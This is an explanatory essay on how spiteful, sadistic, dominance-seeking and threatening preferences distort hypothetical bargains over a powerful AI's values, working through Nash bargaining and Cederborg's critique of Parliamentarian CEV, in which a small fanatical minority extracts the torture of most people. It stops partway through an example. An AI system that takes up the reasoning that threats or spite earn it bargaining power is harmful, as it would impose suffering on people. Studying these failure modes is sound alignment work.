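# Spiteful, sadistic and threatening preferences in hypothetical bargains over AI values

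## What is a value bargain, and which parties cause trouble in it?

A value bargain is an imagined negotiation among people, or among delegates who represent them, whose outcome determines an AI's goals. Someone works out, or builds a machine to work out, what the parties would agree to if they could all negotiate, and the AI then pursues that agreement. The proposal belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on goals people endorse, and its best-known versions concern a system powerful enough to shape everyone's future. Some people want others to fare badly, to suffer or to be ruled, and a bargain among everyone includes them. Any such wish is called a hostile preference.

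### Why settle a goal by agreement

The more obvious plan is to write down the right values and build them into the AI. *Against Coercion* (2026) explains why nobody has an adequate list. Ethicists who start from duties, consequences, agreement or character arrive at different lists, and they also disagree about what would qualify a value for inclusion. The paper grants that this does not prove there is no correct list, but it does mean that whoever builds the AI would have to pick one over the objections of everyone who holds another. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, also doubted his own competence to write such a list. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he expected that if he dared to set down ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

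People who disagree about an answer may still agree on how to find it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on a site that explains ideas in AI alignment, gives the example of two physicists. Millikan believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan believes it is a million times smaller. Neither wants an AI to be given the other's figure, and both would think a compromise figure was wrong. But both could accept an AI that weighs the evidence by probability theory with a preference for simple hypotheses, since each expects it to confirm his own figure.

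The analogy with physics is imperfect because an electron has a mass that physicists can discover, whereas two people with opposed values may still disagree after learning every fact. Arbital predicts that some disagreement of this kind will remain. A procedure can still treat such people fairly, and a bargain is one way to specify what fair treatment would be. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) make the current version of this case in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*. They treat a contract as an agreement that self-interested people freely enter because each expects to do better under it than by taking the best outside option. They argue that basing an AI's decisions on such contracts avoids domination, in which one party simply imposes its view on the rest. The agreement has to be hypothetical because nobody can convene everyone a decision affects.

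Bargaining also appears in less speculative work. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, lists a Nash bargaining method among the ways to train a system on the conflicting preferences of several groups. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people negotiate separate norms for many AI systems, each with its own social role, and rejects the aim of fitting one powerful system to the preferences of humanity as a whole. A value bargain over the goal of one very powerful AI is more ambitious, and who takes part matters more.

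The most discussed project of that sort is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI do what humanity's idealised preferences would agree on. Idealisation means replacing a person's actual preferences with those she would have if she were better informed and more reflective. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B, so in a sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this from facts to character by asking what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, were more the person he wishes he were, and had grown up further in the company of others. The AI would model every living person in this way and act where the results converge. A strong and settled preference of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one of 60%, so convergence is not a simple majority vote. Yudkowsky wanted the outcome to be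 a starting point that people's idealised selves could rewrite or throw out.

That leaves open how to weigh one idealised will against another, and later writers proposed to settle this by negotiation. They borrowed from the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who had devised an imaginary parliament for a person unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. If the delegates represent people instead of theories, the parliament becomes a value bargain. Thomas Cederborg calls one version, in which delegates negotiate as if a randomly drawn vote would decide, Parliamentarian CEV (PCEV). Bostrom called his own model imprecise. When readers of a forum post, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, tried to make it exact, one of them turned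 to the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining and found two things still undefined: how to express a delegate's preferences as numbers, and what happens if the delegates fail to agree.

### Two people and one unit

Suppose Ann and Ben can divide 1 unit of some resource if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, neither gets any. Ann cares only about her own share, x, and Ben only about his, 1 − x.

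A utility function gives a higher number to whatever a person likes better, and it gives a gamble the average of the numbers for its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. For Ann and Ben we can use the share itself, so her utility is x and his is 1 − x. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, noted that a utility function still represents the same preferences after one multiplies it by any positive number or adds a constant to it. Each person's scale can be changed separately in this way, so Ann and Ben may not be equally pleased when they both score 0.5.

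The feasible set contains every pair of utilities that some agreement could bring about. Here it is the triangle of all pairs of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 or less, with a total below 1 if part of the resource is wasted. The sloping edge, where the numbers add up to exactly 1, is the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements from which one person can gain only if another loses. The disagreement point is what each party gets without an agreement, which is (0, 0) for Ann and Ben.

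The Nash bargaining solution is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. For Ann and Ben, the product is x(1 − x), where x is Ann's share. It is 0.09 if Ann takes nine tenths and 0.24 if she takes six tenths. It is largest, at 0.25, when she takes half, so the solution gives each of them half. With more parties, the product includes everyone's gains, and Levine and colleagues use it to express the ideal agreement in their formal treatment.

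Why a product, of all things? Nash did not assume it. He laid down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, which *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists under their modern names:

- Pareto optimality: no other agreement would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options that the parties would not have chosen disappear, their choice stays put.
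- Invariance: rescaling anyone's utility numbers makes no difference.

The proof starts with any bargaining problem and rescales both utilities so that the feasible point with the largest product of gains becomes (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, the parties could gamble between it and (1, 1), with most of the weight on (1, 1), and reach a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of point. The feasible set therefore fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two parties and has one side along the line where utilities add up to 2. If everything in that square were available, symmetry and Pareto optimality would force the answer (1, 1). Removing the points that were not available in the original problem does not remove (1, 1), so by independence it is still the answer.

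The conditions don't depend on what the parties want. Ann's utility could stand for land, prayer or solitude, and the argument would be the same. The content of a preference still affects the result through the shape of the utility function. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which one party's utility is her share, x, and the other's is the square root of his, so he is already 71% satisfied with half. The product of their utilities, x√(1 − x), is highest when she takes two thirds, so the party who is easier to satisfy gets less.

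Changing the disagreement point also changes the split. If Ann would get 0.4 and Ben nothing when talks fail, the product becomes (x − 0.4)(1 − x), and Ann takes 0.7. In a wage dispute, one can find out roughly what would happen if talks broke down. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls the disagreement point the "status quo", which suggests a fact one could look up. There is no such fact for a negotiation among all humanity that never takes place. The designer has to specify the fallback but usually leaves it implicit, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* observes of multi-agent systems in general.

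Bargaining looks best where people want different things. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, two parties start by splitting one unit equally. They then learn that the unit has two dimensions, and that one of them cares only about the first and the other only about the second. Both can now get everything they want, so their payoffs rise from (½, ½) to (1, 1). Much of the hope for value bargains rests on cases like this, since a rich enough future could hold what most people want without much conflict.

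That hope assumes, as the example does, that each person's utility depends only on her own share. Nash made a related assumption in the simple case he considered, that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent.

### Four parties who break the picture

Suppose Ann no longer cares only about her own affairs. Her concern with other people could take several forms, which a small test helps to tell apart. She can pull a lever that makes Ben lose something he values. Nobody would gain any goods from this, and neither Ben nor anyone else would ever learn that she did it.

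Ann is spiteful if she gives negative weight to how well Ben fares. If her utility is x − ½(1 − x), for example, she pulls the lever, because she would give up 0.1 of her own share to reduce Ben's by anything more than 0.2. Her spite does not require Ben to be in pain or to know that anything has happened, and she would be nearly as content if he had never had what he lost. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a buyer who has bound himself to pay no more than $16,000 for a house. Schelling remarks that the seller has lost unless enraged enough to withhold the house "in sheer spite". Such a seller gives up a price he would otherwise have taken so that the buyer goes without.

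A sadistic Ann enjoys Ben's suffering or values it for its own sake, so she pulls the lever if it hurts him. An empty world could satisfy a spiteful person, but a sadist needs a living victim who feels the pain, so she wants to use resources in a way that no division of shares describes. The victim need not be one of the bargainers. Yudkowsky imagines that four fifths of humanity turn out to be "bastards" who endorse a rule that anyone with computing power may do what they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule harms nobody who has a vote, and it passes. Those voters need not be sadists themselves, because they could support the rule simply by wanting the freedom and not caring who suffers as a result.

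If Ann has a dominance preference, she wants to rank above Ben or to have power over him. She will pull the lever if it brings Ben below her, but may not bother if he is already there. She might even be kind to him, since she would be satisfied with a contented servant but not with a miserable equal. Yudkowsky's example is a man called Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. Wishes like his conflict in a way that wishes for land or leisure do not, because two people cannot each rank above the other, however many resources there are.

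The remaining party, the threatener, causes Ben trouble without bearing him any ill will. A threat is a harmful act that a party does not want for itself but commits to in order to get something for not doing it. Schelling gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless someone gives him $10. He does not want to be stabbed and makes the threat only to get the money. If Ann is merely a threatener, she has no reason to touch the lever when she is alone with it, nobody will find out, and nobody would give her anything to leave it alone.

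The spiteful, sadistic and dominance-seeking parties each lose something they want when the harm or subordination does not happen, so a concession to them compensates for a real sacrifice. The threatener gives up nothing by refraining, and would refrain without compensation if she had never seen a chance to get any. In a real negotiation she can be hard to distinguish from the other three, and she gains from the confusion, just as Schelling's man is more likely to get his $10 if his eyes are bloodshot. In a hypothetical bargain the confusion should disappear, because the usual models, including Nash's, assume that each party fully knows the other's preferences. The threat itself may still work, since a person can commit to an act that everyone knows she would hate. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) added threats, which Nash had left out in 1950.

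Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023. He warned about people who would make life terrible for others because they genuinely want to, not as a negotiating tactic, and he credited Cederborg with spotting this danger.

### The person who wants wrongdoers punished

Many people want wrongdoers to be punished, which means making them worse off. Fred, the man with the boxes, reappears in Yudkowsky's essay with a plan to kill a neighbour called Steve, who he says hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind and finding that this reason is a cover for hatred, which makes Fred a spiteful party. If Fred hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him.

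But the inspection might have supported Fred's account. Perhaps he only wants Steve to stop, so any painless way of stopping him would do, and the harm is just a means. Or perhaps he wants Steve to suffer because Steve deserves it, and would still want this if Steve could never hurt anyone again. The second case is harder. Fred would then pull a lever that harmed Steve, in secret and for no pay, just as a sadist would, but he would stop if he learned that Steve was innocent. He has a hostile preference under the definition, but he sees himself as asking for justice, and many people who would gladly exclude the sadist would side with him. A rule based only on whether a person wants another to fare badly cannot distinguish Fred from the sadist, and a rule based on reasons has to specify which reasons are good.

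### A seat for every value

That last demand is awkward for advocates of bargaining, who recommend it because nobody has to judge whose values are good. Neutrality here means not favouring any party's values when choosing the AI's goal. Yudkowsky treats it as a matter of professional ethics, writing that the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He supports this with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are clever, cautious and honestly afraid of getting their AI wrong. We would advise them to ask what they and everyone else in the world would think if they knew more, rather than build in their present convictions. The al-Qaeda programmers would give an American atheist the same advice, so Yudkowsky concludes that he should take it.

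He applies the principle strictly. When someone suggests that CEV extrapolate people's compassion and leave out their hatred, he replies that the judgement that compassion is better itself comes from human beings, so it should enter through their own wish to be better people and not through a programmer's filter. He calls the vote to permit torture "a real possibility" but still will not adjust the procedure to prevent it, because he thinks anyone who tampers until the result looks right may as well give up the procedure. His safeguard is an off switch, held by someone who may stop the outcome but not edit it.

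Others who favour agreement do set limits. Levine and colleagues count a contract as binding only if it is free of deception, manipulation and coercion. Bostrom wanted to stipulate that his parliamentarians do not engage in blackmail, though he admitted that he and Ord had no full specification of what that covers. Both limits concern how a party negotiates, and one can defend them as rules of fair play that apply whatever the party wants. They restrict a party who makes threats, but not a woman who openly hates her neighbour and bargains for his ruin in good faith, without threatening anyone.

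To keep her out, somebody would have to object to what she wants. Utility theory offers no grounds for this because, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They count anti-social preferences among the unsolved problems in aligning AI with human preferences. The economist John Harsanyi thought that moral reasoning should exclude such preferences, and most readers will be drawn to that view. But the woman can answer that the others promised her a procedure that takes no side between values, and that they are now taking sides against hers. If neutrality is the reason to bargain, on what grounds could anyone exclude a value?

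## How does a wish to harm others become bargaining power?

A hostile party can gain from a bargain over AI values in two ways. He may lose less than the others if talks fail, because he is content to see them go without. Or the others may have more to lose, because the disagreement point (the outcome if talks fail) includes a chance that he gets to hurt them. The first advantage helps him even if he cannot harm anyone. The second can win him the whole future, a flaw that Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 in the parliamentary version of CEV.

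### Spite with a harmless fallback

Ann and Ben are dividing one unit again, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ann still cares only about her own share, x, but Ben is now spiteful. His utility is his own share minus s times Ann's, (1 − x) − sx, which simplifies to 1 − (1 + s)x. The number s measures his spite. At s = 1, he minds Ann's getting an extra tenth of the unit as much as he would mind losing a tenth himself. At s = 0, he cares only about his own share, and a negative s makes him kind, since her share then adds to his utility. Whatever the value of s, he has no means of hurting Ann and can only refuse to agree.

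The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, x(1 − (1 + s)x). This product is a parabola that equals zero when Ann gets nothing and when she gets 1/(1 + s). It peaks halfway between those points, so Ann gets x = 1/(2(1 + s)).

| Ben's attitude to Ann's share | s | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds it as much as he values his own | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Minds it half as much | 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
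| Indifferent | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mildly kind | −0.25 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Values it half as much as his own | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The rule gives Ben more resources if he is spiteful towards Ann and fewer if he is kind to her. If he cares about Ann half as much as he cares about himself, he gets nothing, even though he would still prefer to keep the whole unit.

Spite gives Ben bargaining power by changing which deals he would rather refuse. A selfish Ben would accept any share, however small, over nothing. At s = 1, Ben would rather see the unit go to waste than let Ann have more than half of it, because a failed negotiation leaves her with nothing too. Only the deals that give Ann half or less are still possible, and she gets the midpoint of that range, a quarter of the unit. In a real negotiation Ben would have to convince Ann that he would really refuse, but in a hypothetical one he wouldn't,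 because everybody's preferences are known.

A defender of the rule could answer that it does not reward spite, because Ben's utility is 1/2 in every row of the table, halfway between no deal and his best possible deal. On this view, the extra quarter he gets at s = 1 only compensates him for the utility he loses when Ann does well.

This result is more defensible than it sounds, because a Ben without spite could have the same utilities. Suppose he wants the unit for a farm and has to spend half of it draining the land. His utility is his share minus a half. Doubling that gives 1 − 2x, the utility of the spiteful Ben at s = 1. Under Nash's conditions, multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the outcome, so this Ben also gets three quarters. After he pays for drainage, he and Ann have a quarter each, which most people would call fair. The rule uses only utilities,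 so it cannot cover the farmer's drainage costs without also compensating the spiteful man. To treat the two differently, someone has to look at what Ben wants and disapprove of the spite.

If Ann is as spiteful as Ben, neither has an advantage and they again get equal shares, but both gain less from agreeing. When both have s = 1, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, and both consider an equal split no better than burning the unit.

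A larger group does not necessarily dilute the bargaining power that comes from spite. Suppose 99 selfish people and one spiteful person are dividing a resource, and any of them can block the agreement. If all 100 were selfish, each would get 1%. If the spiteful person minds each unit that goes to anybody else as much as he values a unit of his own, the product of everyone's gains is largest when he gets 50.5% and the other 99 share 49.5%. If he minds only how the others do on average, he gets about 2%. The first kind of spite grows with the number of people it is aimed at, so one person can get a large share even when bargaining with a whole population.

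However spiteful Ben becomes, Ann never ends up worse off than if she got nothing, which is her outcome without a deal, because nobody in this setting can harm her. This changes when the fallback includes a chance of harm.

### A vote that everyone treats as a lottery

Bostrom proposed the parliament of delegates in a 2009 blog post. The Arbital article adapted it to CEV in 2016, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord published a fuller account in 2021. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on all three texts to describe PCEV.

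The delegates negotiate and then vote on what the AI will do. They must act as if someone will draw one ballot and carry out the choice on it. No one actually draws a ballot; the rule is meant to affect how they bargain.

The prospect of a random draw protects minorities. Cederborg notes that if delegates expected a majority vote instead, any united majority, however narrow, could do anything it wanted to everyone else. With a draw, a group with 1% of the ballots has a 1% chance of getting its way on everything, and it can trade that chance for something it cares about more. Arbital uses a similar idea to reassure animal-rights activists that they need not seize control of CEV to protect animals. According to the article, few people would gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objects should be able to prevent it.

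The pretence also fixes the disagreement point. If the delegates agree on nothing, each votes for her favourite future, and the value she expects is the average of what all those futures would be worth to her, weighted by their share of the ballots. Yudkowsky calls this a random-dictator baseline. It is mild enough for most kinds of disagreement, since somebody else's favourite future may be dull or annoying without being terrible. But it also gives every sadist's favourite future a chance of being chosen.

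A reviewer of Cederborg's post suggested clarifying it with a small example of five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. To add numbers, suppose that the other four each value a day with cake at 1 and a day on which the sadist spanks them at −10. If the five fail to agree, there is a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of spanking, so each of the four expects 0.8 − 2 = −1.2. They would do better to let the sadist have all the cake, which would leave them at 0, and would even accept a light smack as well if it was less bad than −1.2. The sadist can get these concessions with the same single vote as everyone else and without threatening anyone.

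### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg designed his own case so that any fault in the outcome would lie with the procedure itself. He assumes that each person's delegate represents her perfectly, which rules out mistakes in idealising people or in turning their wishes into numbers. He also has the delegates vote only once, to choose the successor AI that PCEV should build, because Newberry and Ord show that separate votes on separate questions can produce an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

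A tiny number of people in this world are fanatics, who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. They hold this as a moral conviction, like the traditional belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell, and are not bluffing to get something else. Cederborg compares a maximum punishment, in which the AI uses all its ingenuity to make the heretics suffer, with a lesser punishment that is much less bad but still horrible.

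The negotiation runs as follows.

1. The fanatics' delegates believe that even a few ballots for the maximum punishment give it some chance of happening. Unless they can get a better offer, voting for it is the best way to serve the people they represent.
2. The fanatics would gladly exchange a small chance of the maximum punishment for a near-certainty of the lesser one, so there is an offer that would satisfy them.
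3. The heretics' delegates have to believe in the draw as well. For them, too, a few fanatical ballots mean a real chance of the maximum punishment.
4. The only way to get those ballots withdrawn is to promise that most heretics will vote for the lesser punishment.
5. Most heretics would rather have the lesser punishment for certain than a small chance of the maximum one. Their delegates agree, nearly everybody votes for the lesser punishment, and the AI carries it out.

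Some invented numbers illustrate why the heretics give in. Suppose one person in a hundred is a fanatic, and a heretic values the future she wants at 1, the lesser punishment at −1,000 and the maximum punishment at −1,000,000. Without a deal, her expected value is 0.99 − 10,000, or about −9,999, so she prefers the lesser punishment. A fanatic might value the maximum punishment at 1, the lesser one at 0.05 and a world without punishment at 0. The draw is worth only 0.01 to him, so he also prefers the deal, under which 99% of the population will be tortured.

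Cederborg finds only one limit on how bad the lesser punishment can be, which is that a clever enough AI must be able to think of something far worse. In his deliberately extreme example, the AI creates 10¹⁵ new minds for each heretic, designed so that she cares about them as much as she can care about anything. It then subjects each mind, for 10¹⁵ subjective years, to the most horrific treatment she can comprehend. The AI might still be able to devise treatment that no heretic could comprehend, which would be the maximum punishment.

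The negotiation compares how strongly people care by scoring outcomes on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. In the invented example, the lesser punishment scores about 0.999 for the heretics, so Cederborg describes them as "essentially indifferent", by this measure, between that punishment and the future they wanted. The worse their worst outcome becomes, the less the differences between other outcomes seem to matter to them, and the easier it is to get them to make concessions.

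Cederborg does not claim that any of this is objectively bad. A man who hates all humans and wants them hurt would see nothing wrong with it, and neither would someone who only wants a powerful AI launched soon and doesn't care which. His argument is for people who, like most readers, do not want to be tortured or to see others tortured. It also needs the premise that the problem is avoidable, and to support this he points to designs that let a person refuse hostile preferences about her.

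Although the heretics are nearly everybody, they may not vote together. Cederborg described a variant in which they don't, in reply to a reader who doubted the outcome. Half the heretics are willing to convert and half are not. The fanatics offer to spare the converts in exchange for their votes to punish the rest. A convertible heretic's delegate accepts, because that is the only way to protect the person it represents from the maximum punishment. The majority splits, though it could easily win a count, because its delegates have to treat the vote as a random draw.

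### How few are enough?

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added to the Arbital article in 2023, and he put it more simply. The problem arises from what he called negative skew, meaning that the same resources can make a person's life far worse than they can make it better. In his example, an opponent can produce −100 for you with the same resources that an ally could use to produce at most +1. He concluded that if 1% of the population truly prefers to create a Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good, compared to nothing, then they can "steal the entire future".

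If no deal is reached, an ordinary person has a 99% chance of Heaven, worth 1, and a 1% chance of Hell, worth −100. Her expected value is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, slightly worse than 0, the value of getting nothing. She would therefore accept a deal in which the hostile 1% own everything and she gets nothing, provided they leave her alone.

More generally, let p be the hostile share of the population, and suppose an ordinary person values the best outcome at 1 and the worst at −K. Their expected value from the draw is (1 − p) − pK, which is zero when p = 1/(1 + K). If p is any higher, everyone who isn't hostile would rather give up the entire future than face the draw.

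| Skew (K) | Break-even hostile share | Out of 8 billion people | What others expect if 1% are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 billion | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.1% | about 730 million | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.99% | about 79 million | −0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 8 million | −9.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 8,000 | about −9,999 |

In the top row, the worst harm is only as bad as the best outcome is good. A hostile 1% then barely hurts the others, who still expect 0.98 of a possible 1. The random draw is tolerable in a world without skew. The parliament's designers may have had such a world in mind, since people whose moral theories disagree about charity or promises do not usually want one another to suffer.

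The sums favor the procedure by assuming that every ordinary person gets Heaven whenever any ordinary person's ballot is drawn. If ordinary people want different things, the draw is worth less than 1 to them even when no hostile party wins, and the break-even share is lower still.

Yudkowsky called this "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that CEV was probably a bad thing for ordinary humans to attempt anyway. By Cederborg's dating of the article, its proposal had stood for about seven years. Yudkowsky conceded only the baseline and did not change the rest of CEV, including his refusal to filter out hatred.

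### What they could demand and what they would get

The −0.01 marks the worst deal that ordinary people would accept, but they may not have to accept it. The hostile party gets that deal only if he captures the whole gain from agreeing. Whether he does depends on how the parliament chooses among the many deals that both sides prefer to the draw, and Bostrom's sketch left that choice unspecified.

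Suppose that the hostile party can be satisfied with resources. He takes a share r of the future and harms nobody, which leaves the others with the rest, worth 1 − r to each of them. To him a share r is worth r, and being dictator is worth 1. The draw gives him p on average, so he won't accept less than that. The others will give him up to p(1 + K), where the deal is no better for them than the draw. With 1% hostile (p = 0.01) and K = 1, he can demand between 1% and 2% of the future. With K = 100 the upper limit is 101%, so he can demand all of it.

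The Nash solution picks a point in that range that depends on who counts as a party. If all hundred people count separately, the quantity to maximise at K = 100 is (1.01 − r)⁹⁹ × (r − 0.01), which peaks at r = 0.02. The hostile man doubles his share to 2%, and the other 98% of the future is safe. If the 99 others negotiate as a single party, the exponent disappears and he gets 51%.

Victims therefore lose much less under Nash's rule with a hundred separate parties than Yudkowsky's phrase about stealing the future suggests, but only because K is modest. The hostile man's share is r = p + p²K, which rises linearly with the skew, K. At K = 1,000 he gets 11%, and at K = 9,900 he gets everything. Above that, there are no more resources to give him, and if he enjoys hurting people he can begin to claim some actual harm. K is very high for Cederborg's fanatics, since the worst that a superintelligent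 torturer could devise would presumably be more than 9,900 times as bad as a good future is good. I would not put much weight on any particular value of K, but the procedure sets no upper limit on it.

Cederborg has described a milder case that follows the same pattern. A man wants everybody else punished but would drop the demand in return for a bonus that hurts no one, such as extra resources for himself or more say over what happens in distant galaxies. The more severe the punishment he had in mind, the larger the bonus. If two people have identical plans for the galaxies, the more hateful one will therefore get more galaxies.

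Some hostile parties cannot be satisfied with resources. In his note, Yudkowsky also mentions people who prefer to invert everyone else's utility function, so that whatever is good for others is equally bad for them. No trade can benefit both sides, because ordinary people will not accept less than the −0.01 they expect from the draw, and the inverter will not let them have more. The only possible agreement leaves ordinary people at exactly −0.01, under Nash's rule or any other. In this case the simple sum is the actual result, and 1% of the population has cancelled all the good that the other 99% could have had.

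In the case of Ann and Ben, spite helped the spiteful party because he did not mind if talks failed, but he could at most leave the others with nothing. In the parliament, the others would suffer if talks failed, so they make concessions to avoid that and can end up worse off than if they had received nothing. Both effects arise because the bargaining rule measures each party's claim from the disagreement point, and a hostile party either likes that point more than other people do or makes it worse for them.

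### Are there enough fanatics to matter?

One commenter on Cederborg's post thought the problem unlikely to matter because true fanatics are rare and their votes would count for little. By the break-even formula, a population with a tenth as many fanatics can tolerate roughly ten times the skew, so the objection is sound if K is known and moderate, but fails if K has no known limit. In the version with heretics, the fanatics can extract a punishment at most about p times as bad as the maximum one. If one person in a million is a fanatic, that limit is a millionth of the worst thing a superintelligence can devise, and nobody knows how bad a millionth of that would be.

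There is some evidence of how many people have such wishes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a survey of 1,084 people that asked whether, if hell does not exist, humans should build one to make evil people suffer terribly forever. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% gave all three answers.

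These shares are far above Yudkowsky's 1%, and at 11% the break-even skew is only about 8. But I doubt that the shares should be taken at face value. Agreeing with a sentence in a questionnaire has no consequences for the respondent, and the sample covers at least six countries, with fewer than 200 people per country on average. The respondents were also asked about evil people, and most of them presumably did not expect to be counted among the evil, whereas Cederborg's fanatics want to punish everyone outside their own group. Still, the survey undermines the confident assumption that hardly anyone wants a hell. Whether those who want one would still want it after reflection is a separate question, and the commenter guessed that no one would.

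Cederborg replied that the religious fanatics are only an illustration. A population without any religion would show the same pattern, he argued, because PCEV gives the most influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others, whatever their reasons. To show how ordinary such people might look, he described two animal-rights activists. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff says that he does too, but he really wants people to have the correct morality, and he assumes that they would have it if they were better informed. When Jeff learns that many of them would still eat meat even if they knew everything about factory farming, he decides that they deserve punishment. The two men are practically impossible to tell apart in a political conversation, but one Jeff has more influence in a PCEV negotiation than a large number of Todds.

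This seems right about the direction of the effect, which matters for more than fanatics. If so, a movement's influence in the parliament would come mostly from its most punitive members, even if they were a small minority. But the size of the effect in a real population depends on p and K, and the example of Jeff gives no evidence about either.

Another reader compared the argument to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger extracts money by promising an enormous reward, or threatening an enormous harm, that is extremely unlikely to come about. Many people think a sensible agent should ignore such offers. Cederborg answered that a probability of one in a hundred, or even one in a thousand, is not minute in that sense, and that by a "tiny number" of fanatics he had not meant a negligible one. This answer works for the middle rows of the table but is weaker for the bottom rows, where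 a few thousand people out of 8 billion control the result only because the possible harm is so vast. Anyone who distrusts reasoning from minute probabilities of vast harms has reason to distrust those rows too.

A related objection is that the maximum punishment may not be so much worse than the lesser one, because a person's capacity to care may have a limit and torture on the scale that Cederborg describes may already be near it. He agreed that if people's preferences were mapped to numbers in that way, the heretics would refuse the lesser punishment. In the invented example above, they would refuse if the maximum punishment were −10,000 instead of −1,000,000, since they would then expect about −99 from the draw. He thought such a mapping unreasonable, because a heretic has to be able to comprehend the lesser punishment but not the maximum one. Even if he is wrong about that, a limit on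 caring would only limit how severe a punishment the heretics would accept. The fanatics would propose something milder, and with a maximum of −10,000 the heretics would still accept any punishment no worse than about −99.

The commenter who called fanatics rare also questioned the skew. Evolution has made animals that can suffer much more than they can enjoy themselves, perhaps because a fatal injury harms an animal more than a good meal helps it. Minds designed for their own welfare might be capable of roughly equal happiness and suffering. In a future full of such minds, K would be close to 1, and a hostile 1% would get about 2% at most. The commenter was not overwhelmingly confident about this, and there are two reasons for doubt. First, the delegates represent people alive now, who have the old skew, and the possibility of happier minds later does not make them less afraid of being tortured.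 Second, a hostile dictator would choose which minds to make and would have no reason to make ones that are hard to hurt. The minds in Cederborg's lesser punishment were designed to be easy to hurt.

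## Why do threats that nobody wants to carry out still get paid?

Cederborg's fanatics wanted to hurt the heretics, but a threatener would rather not hurt anyone. If the bargaining goes as expected, she never has to. Her threat still gets her a better deal, because it makes the disagreement point worse for the other side.

### Choosing what happens if talks fail

In his 1950 paper, Nash took the disagreement point as given. In 1953 he let the parties choose it, in four steps.

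1. Each party picks an act that it will have to carry out if the talks fail.
2. Each party learns what the other has picked.
3. Each party states a demand.
4. If the available outcomes can satisfy both demands, both parties get what they asked for. If not, both acts go ahead.

Nash saw that a threatener would not usually want to carry out her threat once it had failed, so the model needs something that forces her to. This is why the first step says that the parties "have to" carry out their acts. Given the two acts, he argued that the parties would settle on his 1950 solution, measured from the outcome those acts would produce. The parties therefore compete through the acts they choose in the first step.

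Suppose Ann and Ben can pay each other in money, which both value equally, and can earn a total of T if they cooperate. If the talks fail, Ann ends up with a and Ben with b. Agreement is worth T − a − b more than failure, and they split this surplus equally. Ann gets a + (T − a − b)/2, which simplifies to T/2 + (a − b)/2. Only the difference between a and b affects how they divide T, so lowering Ben's fallback by a pound helps Ann as much as raising her own by a pound.

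If T is 100 and Ann and Ben would each have 20 after a failure, they get 50 each. Suppose Ann then commits to an act that, after a failure, would take 10 from her and 40 from Ben. The fallback is now 10 for her and −20 for him, the surplus is 110, and she gets 65 to his 35. She gains 15 even though her own fallback is worse. She benefits from committing to any act that would hurt Ben more than it hurts her, even if she has nothing against him.

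Ben can also commit to an equally damaging act. The two threats then cancel and each gets 50 again, but failed talks would now leave both at −30 instead of 20. In Nash's model this extra danger makes neither of them worse off because the talks never fail.

### The pianist and the trumpeter

Braithwaite (1955), in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, applied similar reasoning to two neighbours who disturb each other with their music. Luke plays classical piano and Matthew plays jazz trumpet, and they have to decide who plays on which evenings. In Braithwaite's figures, Luke's utility comes first in each pair:

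| | Matthew plays | Matthew is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Luke plays | 1, 2 | 7, 3 |
| Luke is silent | 4, 10 | 2, 1 |

Each man most wants to play alone, and his second choice is to listen to the other. Of the two remaining outcomes, Luke prefers silence and Matthew prefers both of them playing at once.

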